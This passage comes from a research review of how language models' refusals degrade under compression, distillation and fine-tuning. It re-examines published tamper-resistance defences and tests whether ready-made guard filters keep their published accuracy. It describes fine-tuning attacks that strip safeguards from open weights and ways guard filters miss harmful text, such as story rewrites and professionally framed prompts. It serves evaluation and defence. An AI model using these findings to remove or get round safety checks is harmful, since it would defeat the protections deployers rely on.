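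Compression can also make a model refuse more, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 harmful requests before compression, 11.00% after compression with AWQ and 19.00% after compression with a simpler 4-bit method. The compressed versions differed from the original by 11 and 13 requests, so chance could explain the differences.

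The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compressed Qwen2.5-7B to four bits with GPTQ. Its accuracy on medical exams barely changed, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests, as judged by keywords, fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The model lost more than a sixth of its refusals, but because the fall was only 6.6 percentage points, it wouldn't qualify as hidden danger under Kadadekar's definition. A threshold in percentage points can miss large proportional losses in models that had low refusal rates to begin with.

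A compression method's effect on safety also depends on the model. When Kharinaev and colleagues had an AI judge score answers to their own set of questions, QUIK preserved Llama-3.1-8B's safety better than AWQ did (93.25% safe answers against 89.50%), but AWQ did better on Mistral-7B (83.13% against 76.38%). Each method protects some weights at the expense of others. Whether it protects the ones that refusals depend on seems to vary from model to model, and nobody can yet predict it from a model's specifications.

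Model size also matters. *One Model, Two Precisions* notes that compression harms larger models far less, and four of Kadadekar's six models have about three billion weights or fewer. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of their main model. At four bits, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 56.67% to 77.56%, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive and incoherent, so some of that rise may reflect general damage to the model more than a greater tendency to comply with harmful requests.

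Models labelled "4-bit" can also differ greatly in what gets rounded. The methods above mostly round only the weights, but some systems also round the activations to speed up the arithmetic. When Wee and colleagues rounded both to four bits with GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice safety quiz fell from 62.6% to 36.6%, and the model could barely predict ordinary text. The best of the existing methods they compared kept the score at 57.5%. A record of the tested precision therefore has to include the number of bits, the format and what was compressed.

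### Compressing the model's working memory

The key-value cache stores numbers that a model reuses as it generates text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with the earlier keys to find which tokens are relevant, then combines their values. Caching the keys and values avoids recomputing them for every new token, but the cache grows with the length of the conversation. For long documents it can take up most of the memory in use, so many operators compress it.

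Cache compression happens while the model is running and does not change the checkpoint file. Two teams could run the same safety test on identical files and get different results because only one had turned on cache compression in its serving software.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They kept the weights at 16 bits and compressed only the cache. Their main measure takes the harmful requests that a model refused beforehand and counts how many it fulfils afterwards. On the 520 requests in one test set, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen almost nothing. (The measure ignores any new refusals, so the net change could be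 smaller.)

Xu and colleagues concluded that no single precision is safe for all models. When compressed to the same precision, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%, or about four refusals. Qwen's perplexity also rose enormously, so ordinary monitoring would have caught that failure. Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals at three bits but lost 91.8% of them at two.

An 8-bit cache can also weaken a model's refusals. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one standard 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with another. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit steps, it lost only 0.2%. The two vLLM formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision. The small changes that Kadadekar measured for 8-bit weights therefore don't carry over to an 8-bit cache.

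Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to the shared step size. Each position in a key is a channel, and some channels vary much more than others. Suppose one ranges from −16 to 16 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. At 4 bits, a step size shared by both has to be about 16/7, or 2.3, so every value in the narrow channel rounds to zero. A model whose refusals depend on narrow channels can stop refusing while most of its output looks normal.

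This account suggests giving smaller groups of channels their own step. Using groups of 64 reduced Mistral's loss from 15.2% to 7.3%, and Gemma's loss at two bits from about 92% to 2.7%. It did almost nothing for Qwen, but leaving the cache uncompressed in Qwen's first two layers cut its loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Finding the right remedy for a model took about 35 minutes on a graphics card. An operator with enough memory could avoid the problem by leaving the entire cache uncompressed.

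### Two defences for compressed models

Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, a method for repairing a model's safety behaviour after compression. It runs each prompt in a calibration set through both the original model and the compressed one. It then uses direct preference optimization, a standard training method, to raise the probability that the compressed model gives the original's answer relative to its own. To limit side effects, it updates only the weights scored as most important to safety, by default the top 60%.

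With harmless calibration data, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.8% of harmful requests. The original had complied with 0.3%, and models compressed with three other 4-bit methods that also train on the data complied with between 16.9% and 42.3%. The repair took 1.2 hours on a graphics card. Ordinary preference training on all the weights worked about as well but took three to eight times as long, so the benefit of selecting weights is mainly speed. Selecting too few weights is risky, since the compressed model still complied with 13.9% of the requests when the method updated only the top 20%.

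Critical weight protection, from Al Hakim and colleagues, acts during compression and involves no retraining. It estimates how sensitive the model's behaviour is to each weight, first on harmful requests and then on ordinary instructions, and scores the weight θ as

score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

where I_safe and I_gen are the two sensitivities and β sets the balance between them. It adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, and compresses the rest to four with AWQ.

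The results look excellent, perhaps suspiciously so. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers to harmful requests in Korean was 15.2% before compression, 9.6% with ordinary AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In English, it rose less, from 83.3% before compression to 90.3% with protection. A method that only leaves some weights unchanged should at best restore the original behaviour, so it isn't clear why the protected model would be so much safer than the original.

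The method also loses much of the reduction in size. By default it keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. The lender's model would take up about 11 gigabytes, compared with roughly four at full 4-bit compression and eight at 8-bit. Since 8-bit weights usually do little harm, a lender with room for 11 gigabytes would probably do better with 8-bit compression throughout. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce the size to about 6.4 gigabytes. At that setting, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with fewer harmful requests than the original on two English test sets, although its score on the safety quiz fell by 2.7 points.

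No outside group appears to have published a test of either complete method. The closest is a partial test of Q-resafe by Al Hakim and colleagues, who rebuilt its way of scoring weights and used it in place of their own. Q-resafe's scoring led to less harmful compliance than theirs did on one English test set and more on another. They left out the preference training, which does most of the repair, and they were comparing a rival method with their own. Wee and colleagues criticise Q-resafe for needing extra data and for working only when activations stay uncompressed, but they don't include it in their main comparison. Chen and colleagues tested Q-resafe on only two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B, both now old.

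The lender would face a further problem because it fine-tunes before it compresses. Q-resafe treats the uncompressed model's answers as the ones to imitate, and critical weight protection preserves that model's weights. If fine-tuning has already weakened the model's refusals, both methods would start from a model that is already less safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that another well-behaved model could supply the answers to imitate instead. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) designed *Q-realign* for this situation. It tries to restore the safety lost in fine-tuning during compression, and they report that it took under 40 minutes for a model with seven billion weights on one consumer graphics card.

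### Pruning and distillation

There is little recent evidence on pruning. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several experiments in which removing 1–5% of a model's neurons badly damaged its refusals but left its general abilities mostly intact. These results are a reason for concern because they show that much of the refusal behaviour can depend on a small part of the network. However, the researchers in those experiments deliberately removed the neurons that mattered most for safety, while an engineer who prunes to save memory chooses weights by other criteria.

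*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that ordinary pruning could do similar damage by accident, since a pruning algorithm may treat weights used mainly for refusing as unimportant. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. A 2024 comparison cited by Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantization was generally safer than pruning. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how routine pruning affects refusals.

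*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which student models from several families learned harmless tasks from a teacher model. The students got better at the tasks but also complied with more harmful requests. They had already been through safety training, and the distillation used LoRA, so the result closely resembles the effect of harmless fine-tuning.

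Even distillation meant to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make student models better at resisting manipulative prompts in several languages, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Attacks on the teacher succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe than they had been before distillation. Two proposed explanations are that students magnify their teacher's small weaknesses and that they forget some of their own safety training, as they might in any fine-tuning. Neither experiment tested students with no safety training of their own, which would have to learn all their refusals from the teacher.

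## How far do published defences carry over to new models and settings?

Defences against fine-tuning have a longer record than those for compressed models. Several groups have re-tested the fine-tuning defences on other models, with other data or against harder attacks. Most did much worse than their papers suggested, though a few results held up.

### RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google published a re-test of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because the paper introducing each one stated clearly which attacks the defence should withstand. Later studies have built on the re-test.

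RepNoise trains a model on harmful answers and ordinary text together, minimising

loss = L_ordinary − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_ordinary is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, which training lowers. L_harmful is its error on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set how much each term counts. The aim is to leave little in the model that later training can build on.

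TAR has two stages. The first also pushes activations toward random values, in this case on text about hazardous biology. The second rehearses attacks: it simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current weights θ, then adjusts θ so that the attacked version still does badly. It minimises

loss = α · L_tamper(attack(θ)) + β · L_ordinary(θ)

where L_tamper is high when the simulated attack has worked. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, tried 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

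Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the original checkpoint, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the attacker's training examples, which the original code had fed to the model in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, and restoring the fixed order reproduced them, so the original results were genuine but reflected only one ordering of the examples. At two of the three learning rates (the size of each training step), the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as Llama-2 with no defence.

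TAR's results were just as sensitive to chance. Before any tampering, the model protected with TAR scored about 25% on hazardous knowledge. According to the TAR paper, the score stayed near 25% after two of the three attacks that Qi and colleagues later repeated, and rose to about 45% after the third. In the worst of five new runs, it passed 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

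Because an attacker can try again, the worst run matters most. A deployer who fine-tunes a model once gets one result from a similar range of results, and can't tell from a published average whether it is unusually good.

The choice of training software mattered too. When Qi and colleagues rebuilt the attack on RepNoise with a widely used Hugging Face training library, it succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as an undefended one. An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked reliably after a small change to its settings that the original tests hadn't covered. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had relied on making the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps.

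That would mean the hazardous knowledge was still in the model, and a further experiment supports this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models on data that contained none of the supposedly deleted material. The TAR model recovered much of its hazardous knowledge, and the RepNoise model started answering harmful questions again after training on 100 harmless examples. This is the closest their study comes to the lender's situation, but the harmless examples weren't typical. One set gave the model a new persona, and the other came from earlier research on which harmless examples do the most damage. Fine-tuning on a few thousand loan files might therefore weaken the defences much less.

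The TAR team also released a corrected checkpoint after finding biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Because of this text, the training had protected some of what it was supposed to remove. Removing the text eliminated the first checkpoint's jump in score under the normal chat format, described earlier, but the new checkpoint often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

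| Test | No defence | First TAR checkpoint | Corrected checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), % correct | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, % | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, % | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions (higher is less fluent) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

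The corrected checkpoint beat the first on most of these tests, but it scored only 4.8% on school maths, which is too low to be useful to a lender. Both checkpoints also complied with general harmful requests more often than the undefended model did, which a team testing only for knowledge of bioweapons would have missed.

The TAR paper's main table hid another weakness by averaging the results of all 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on one method and only two used LoRA, so the LoRA attacks, which largely broke the defence, made up just 7% of the average.

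### Two reports on Vaccine

Vaccine, also from 2024, disturbs a model's activations while the model is learning to refuse harmful requests. At each step it looks for the small disturbance δ that most increases the training error, and trains the model to refuse in spite of it:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ, δ), for all small δ

If the refusals can survive that, the reasoning goes, they may also survive later fine-tuning.

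Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a model fine-tuned on medical data with Vaccine complied with 99% of harmful requests, compared with 14% after the same fine-tuning with no defence. Seth and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on legal text with a method they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine", compared with 51.9% with no defence.

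| | *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Vaccine | "SafeGrad/Vaccine" in the text, "SafeGrad" in the results table |
| Fine-tuning data | Medical and finance | Legal, maths and code |
| Measure | Harmful-compliance rate | Mean refusal rate over seven test sets |
| Judge | Not named in the abstract | Trained classifiers, a general-purpose model and, for one test set, typical refusal phrases |
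| Team's stake | Proposes a rival defence | Sells commercial licences for the library that contains the method |

SafeGrad and Vaccine are separate published methods that work differently. SafeGrad removes the part of each training update that conflicts with safety. The results table lists only SafeGrad, so the strong figures are probably SafeGrad's. If so, Seth and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how well Vaccine works, and the two results mostly don't contradict each other.

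The 99% figure is harder to interpret. The proposed explanation is that Vaccine takes the direction of its disturbance from whatever task the model is learning, so if the training data includes no harmful examples, that direction can push the model toward harmful behaviour. This is plausible, because Vaccine was designed for the safety-training stage and the ICML team appears to have run it during ordinary fine-tuning. SafeTune, Seth and colleagues' library, runs it there too. But a poorly chosen disturbance size might also cause such a collapse, and the ICML team had less reason to find good settings for a competing defence than for its own, which scored 4.0% on the medical data.

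A third team used Vaccine at the stage it was designed for. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) built it into four models and then attacked them with harmful training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, under the attack with the highest learning rate, the protected model ended up about as harmful as the unprotected one, so Vaccine helped little but didn't cause a collapse. That makes the stage of use a more likely explanation for the 99%, but it doesn't settle the question because this test used harmful data.

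The ICML paper's finance results are more worrying for the lender. Fine-tuning with no defence led to 81% harmful compliance. Vaccine raised that to 94% and RepNoise to 88.5%. SAP and EWC lowered it only to 73.5% and 78.5%, while the team's own method lowered it to 2.0%. In Seth and colleagues' credit-risk case, fine-tuning on loan decisions lowered the model's general refusal rate by only four points. Both datasets count as finance, so a result for "finance" is weak evidence about a particular firm's files.

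### Repairs compared on the same models

Most papers test a defence on their own damaged model, with their own judge and choice of rival defences. Seth and colleagues compared several defences on the same tests, using models they had fine-tuned on harmless data. The table shows the mean refusal rate for one method from each of three families. Task arithmetic is the basic weight repair described earlier, and NPO is an unlearning method.

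| Model and fine-tuning data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no defence | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Every method helped in every row. Task arithmetic takes seconds and did best where the damage was slight, but in the other three rows it left the models less safe than the originals, and SafeGrad and NPO did better. SafeGrad has an advantage in this comparison because it repeats the fine-tuning from the undamaged original, whereas the other two start from the damaged model.

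Some of these refusal rates are suspiciously high. A model that originally refused 80.3% of harmful requests and now refuses 98.6% may have become safer, or it may be refusing almost everything. The comparison doesn't include the over-refusal rates needed to tell which. Task scores help a little. SafeGrad's maths score was 8.9 points above the undefended fine-tuned model's, so it hadn't simply stopped answering, whereas a repair called SCRUB reduced the maths score to zero.

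All four rows are Llama models. In a wider comparison of eight model-and-dataset pairs from different model families, the three best weight repairs scored within 0.3 points of one another, and Seth and colleagues count them among the few methods that carried over fairly consistently. Seven methods that act during fine-tuning, including TAR, barely beat having no defence and failed to carry over, with mean refusal rates of 22% or less. (The others were LookAhead, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP.)

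This is useful evidence, but each result comes from one run with one random seed, and we know from TAR that the seed can matter a lot. The team also used its own library's versions of the methods, some of which differ from the originals. A method might therefore fail here because it doesn't suit the model or because of a change in the library's version.

Even a method that carries over usually needs retuning. Seth and colleagues tried three weight repairs on their clinical assistant, a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. They tuned each repair's strength or threshold on that model.

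| Version of the clinical model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge, which adjusts the model layer by layer, did best and took 4.3 seconds, but no repair restored the original refusal rates. RESTA increased refusals on one set of requests and reduced them on the other. The full-strength task arithmetic patch that cut refusals to 13.5% also cut the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The patch apparently damaged the model too badly for it to refuse or answer properly.

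In the credit-risk case, a lender that checked the weight repair only with a general safety test would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed. The repair raised general refusals to 93.5%, slightly above the original model's rate. On hostile prompts about fair lending, however, it raised refusals only from zero to 4.2%, and 91.7% of answers still showed bias, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. Adding a steering method brought fair-lending refusals back to the original 8.3% and cut biased answers to 83.3%. The fair-lending percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, in which 8.3% is two refusals.

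Researchers keep publishing new repairs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026) proposes a patch for fine-tuned open models that needs no further training. This would appeal to a lender whose model is already finished, but no outside group seems to have tested it yet.

### SafeLoRA on other tasks

SafeLoRA is one of the few defences that a team with no competing method has re-tested on harmless fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council re-tested it for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

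The method compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and treats the difference as a safety subspace. It then goes through the changes that LoRA made, layer by layer. If P is the operation that projects a change Δ onto the subspace, the rule is

if similarity(Δ, PΔ) < τ, replace Δ with PΔ

A change that lies mostly along the subspace stays as it is, and one that points elsewhere loses the part outside the subspace. The user needs both reference models and a threshold τ, but no extra data or training.

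The team fine-tuned four models on four tasks with checkable answers, with and without SafeLoRA. For ordinary LoRA they took the most accurate checkpoint, as a practitioner would. For SafeLoRA they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest one. The table shows the share of the two larger models' answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
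|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 6.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes/no questions | 7.8% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 5.7% | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave fewer harmful answers than the LoRA checkpoint in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen3-8B on science, where the SafeLoRA checkpoint was also about ten points less accurate. But this comparison favours SafeLoRA, since picking the safest of several checkpoints would make almost any method look safer. When the team picked both checkpoints for accuracy, SafeLoRA gave fewer harmful answers in 11 combinations and more in five, and two of those differences were negligible.

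The largest improvement is also the least trustworthy. After Qwen3-4B learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, Llama Guard classed 48.7% of its replies to harmful questions as harmful, compared with 5.8% when SafeLoRA was applied. Many of the undefended model's replies were just letters, which Llama Guard often misclassified as harmful. SafeLoRA made the model more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain comes from fewer misclassifications.

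SafeLoRA had a mixed effect on accuracy, and the losses could be severe. Its safest checkpoint for Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7% on maths, compared with 68.5% for ordinary LoRA. A lender could reasonably try SafeLoRA, since it takes little compute and seems somewhat more likely than not to improve safety, but the lender couldn't assume from these results that its own model would be safer.

### Stronger and longer attacks

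Two other studies focus on people who have a model's weights and want to remove its safeguards. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. They used nine kinds of modification, two of which were harmless fine-tuning, and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They counted only results where the modification lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. A judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). All 21 models could be modified to score above 0.74.

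Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the defences' developers. Most were about as easy to break as the undefended model. The version protected by CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless content differently, averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as with no defence. After harmless fine-tuning, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This is some evidence that a defence may reduce accidental damage even if attackers can break it. Two of TamperBench's authors also helped create CRL, so an independent replication would be useful.

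TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but at a high price. The TAR model got 18% on the knowledge test and the undefended model about 45%. Part of the gap was a formatting problem, since 22% of TAR's answers left out the letter that the marking program was looking for. When another model did the marking, TAR's score rose to 24%. Its safety benefit also depended on the judge. With a smaller judge model, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76, which looks like a much larger improvement. (That compares averages and the 0.12 compares worst cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

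Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences from scratch on three models, with the original papers' default settings. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) scored within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model its developers had used for their public checkpoints, and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from around 40% to under 10%. Ordinary training on CTRL's mix of data did just as much damage, so the data or settings may be at fault rather than the method's central idea.

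Default settings may understate how well a defence can work on a new model, so the team also tuned two of them to each model. Tuning helped against a much weaker attack. Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without tuning.

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker just keeps going. They surveyed fifteen defences and argue that all of them prepare the model for a limited attacker. Many train on an objective of the form

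loss = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where L_align keeps the model safe and useful, θ′ is the weights after a short simulated attack, and R is a penalty that depends on how the model behaves at that point. TAR's second stage is an example. Nothing in this objective covers what happens after the simulated attack ends, and a real attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model.

To test the argument, they built six of the fifteen defences into four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout training. All 72 attacks left the defended models more harmful than they had been at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the smallest was only 0.022. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared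 with 0.528 for the undefended version.

The main exception is a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B from rising above 0.069. A paper that tested VAA only on Zephyr could have accurately reported excellent protection, but VAA did almost nothing on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, the attack made the defended model more harmful but also cut its general ability from 45.5% to 25.5%. VAA also lowered Zephyr's general ability. Before any attack, the defended model scored 42.5% and the undefended one 66.4%.

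Each attack was run once, with one harmful dataset, so the smaller differences between defences may be due to chance. The overall pattern is probably not due to chance, since it appears on all four models and agrees with TamperBench. These two studies give firms that ship weights to customers or onto devices a strong reason not to rely on a defence inside the weights. They matter less to the lender, which keeps its weights on its own servers.

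### What most often broke transfer

The ranking below gives the most weight to findings that several teams reached independently, and then to experiments that changed one thing at a time.

| Rank | What changed | Evidence that it breaks transfer | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stronger or longer attack | Three teams, more than a dozen defences and several model families | Covers deliberate attacks, not accidents |
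| 2 | The model | Four teams, with clear cases in TAR, VAA and SafeLoRA | Mostly single runs |
| 3 | The random seed or training software | One team, with repeated runs and almost everything else held fixed | Only two defences |
| 4 | The fine-tuning data | SafeLoRA helped on maths and not on science; RepNoise helped slightly on medical data and hurt on finance | Small differences, mostly from single runs |
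| 5 | The defence's own settings | Task arithmetic in the medical case, Booster in TamperBench | Few examples, though one is dramatic |
| 6 | The prompt template | The first TAR checkpoint | One checkpoint |

For accidental damage, the factor in the first row matters less, and the model is the most likely cause. The evidence on fine-tuning data is weaker, but its low rank isn't reassuring, because few teams have varied the data while holding everything else fixed.

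The table omits compression because none of the five teams with detailed re-tests compressed a defended model and tested it again. A lender that repairs its model at 16 bits and deploys it at 4 bits therefore has no outside results showing whether the repair still works.

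## Do ready-made safety filters keep their published accuracy?

The lender could leave its model's weights unchanged and put a ready-made guard model around it. Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) offer guards for download. A guard has its own weights, so fine-tuning or compressing the main model doesn't alter it. The guard may still be much less accurate than its published results suggest, because the text it classifies will differ from the text it was tested on.

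### How a guard works

An input filter reads the user's request before it reaches the main model. An output filter reads the request and the main model's answer before the user sees the answer. With both in place, a harmful request succeeds only if it passes the input filter, the main model complies, and the answer passes the output filter.

Most guards are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get a score out of one. Just before it writes the verdict, the model computes a raw number z for each possible next word, and the score compares two of them:

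score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The filter flags any text that scores above a threshold. Software that reads only the verdict in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

A filter's published accuracy can depend on a threshold choice that no deployer could copy. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The average uses whichever mode scored better on each set. The lender would have to pick one mode, and either one alone averages about 86.

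Adjusting the threshold has little effect on some guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares two guards, each set to flag only 1% of harmless text. A small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful text, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

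### Why the main model matters

An output filter's accuracy may depend on the model it's used with, because it reads that model's answers, whereas an input filter reads the same requests whichever model is used. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on ten models' answers to manipulative prompts. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0 on Llama 2's answers to 91.2 on Starling's. The researchers suggest that guards trained on one model's answers perform poorly on another's. That may be part of the reason, but Meta trained Llama Guard on answers from Llama models, so it should have done well on Llama 2's. The low score may also reflect Llama 2's resistance to most such attacks, because F1 tends to fall when few answers are harmful, even if the guard is just as good at spotting them.

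A filter's accuracy also depends on the style of the answers it checks. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that when harmful answers were rewritten as stories with the same meaning, the share missed rose by 20 percentage points for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, a filter from the research institute Allen AI. Fine-tuning on loan files could easily change an assistant's writing style.

How much an output filter has to block also depends on how often the main model refuses. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by a security vendor's research team, Unit 42, covers the built-in filters of three cloud platforms in early 2025. With the input filters off, the three platforms' output filters blocked two, one and none of the answers to 123 manipulative prompts, largely because the main model had often refused already. These results provide little evidence of how well an output filter would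 work behind a model whose refusals have weakened, which is when the lender would need it most.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, added Llama Guard as an output filter to six models. The change in the share of unsafe requests accepted ranged from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise. A filter that only blocks answers can't cause a rise, so some of these changes are presumably due to chance or grading error.

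### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of the new prompts put the request in a professional setting, such as a supposed supplier asking how to get into a company's vendor database. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

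About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are, so a guard that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set. Young's totals can be used to calculate the share of harmful prompts each guard detected. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
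|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard really did perform worse, but Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets.

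Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy. If its training data included the public prompts or close copies, the guard may have learned those prompts rather than the general skill. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) notes that WildGuard and another guard, Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks named after them.

But Young says the results can't prove contamination, and there are other explanations. The new prompts are less blunt than the public ones, and Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guards. Some are also debatable. One is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard may well be right to allow it. Sampling error is about 8 points either way on the new set, far too little to explain the gap. A better test of contamination would use fresh prompts that match the public ones in style and bluntness. If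 Qwen3Guard failed on those as well, memorisation would be the more likely cause.

A deployer can learn from this result without settling the question. Qwen3Guard handles harmful requests that sound professional less well than its published figure suggests, and the lender's users will mostly write in a professional setting.

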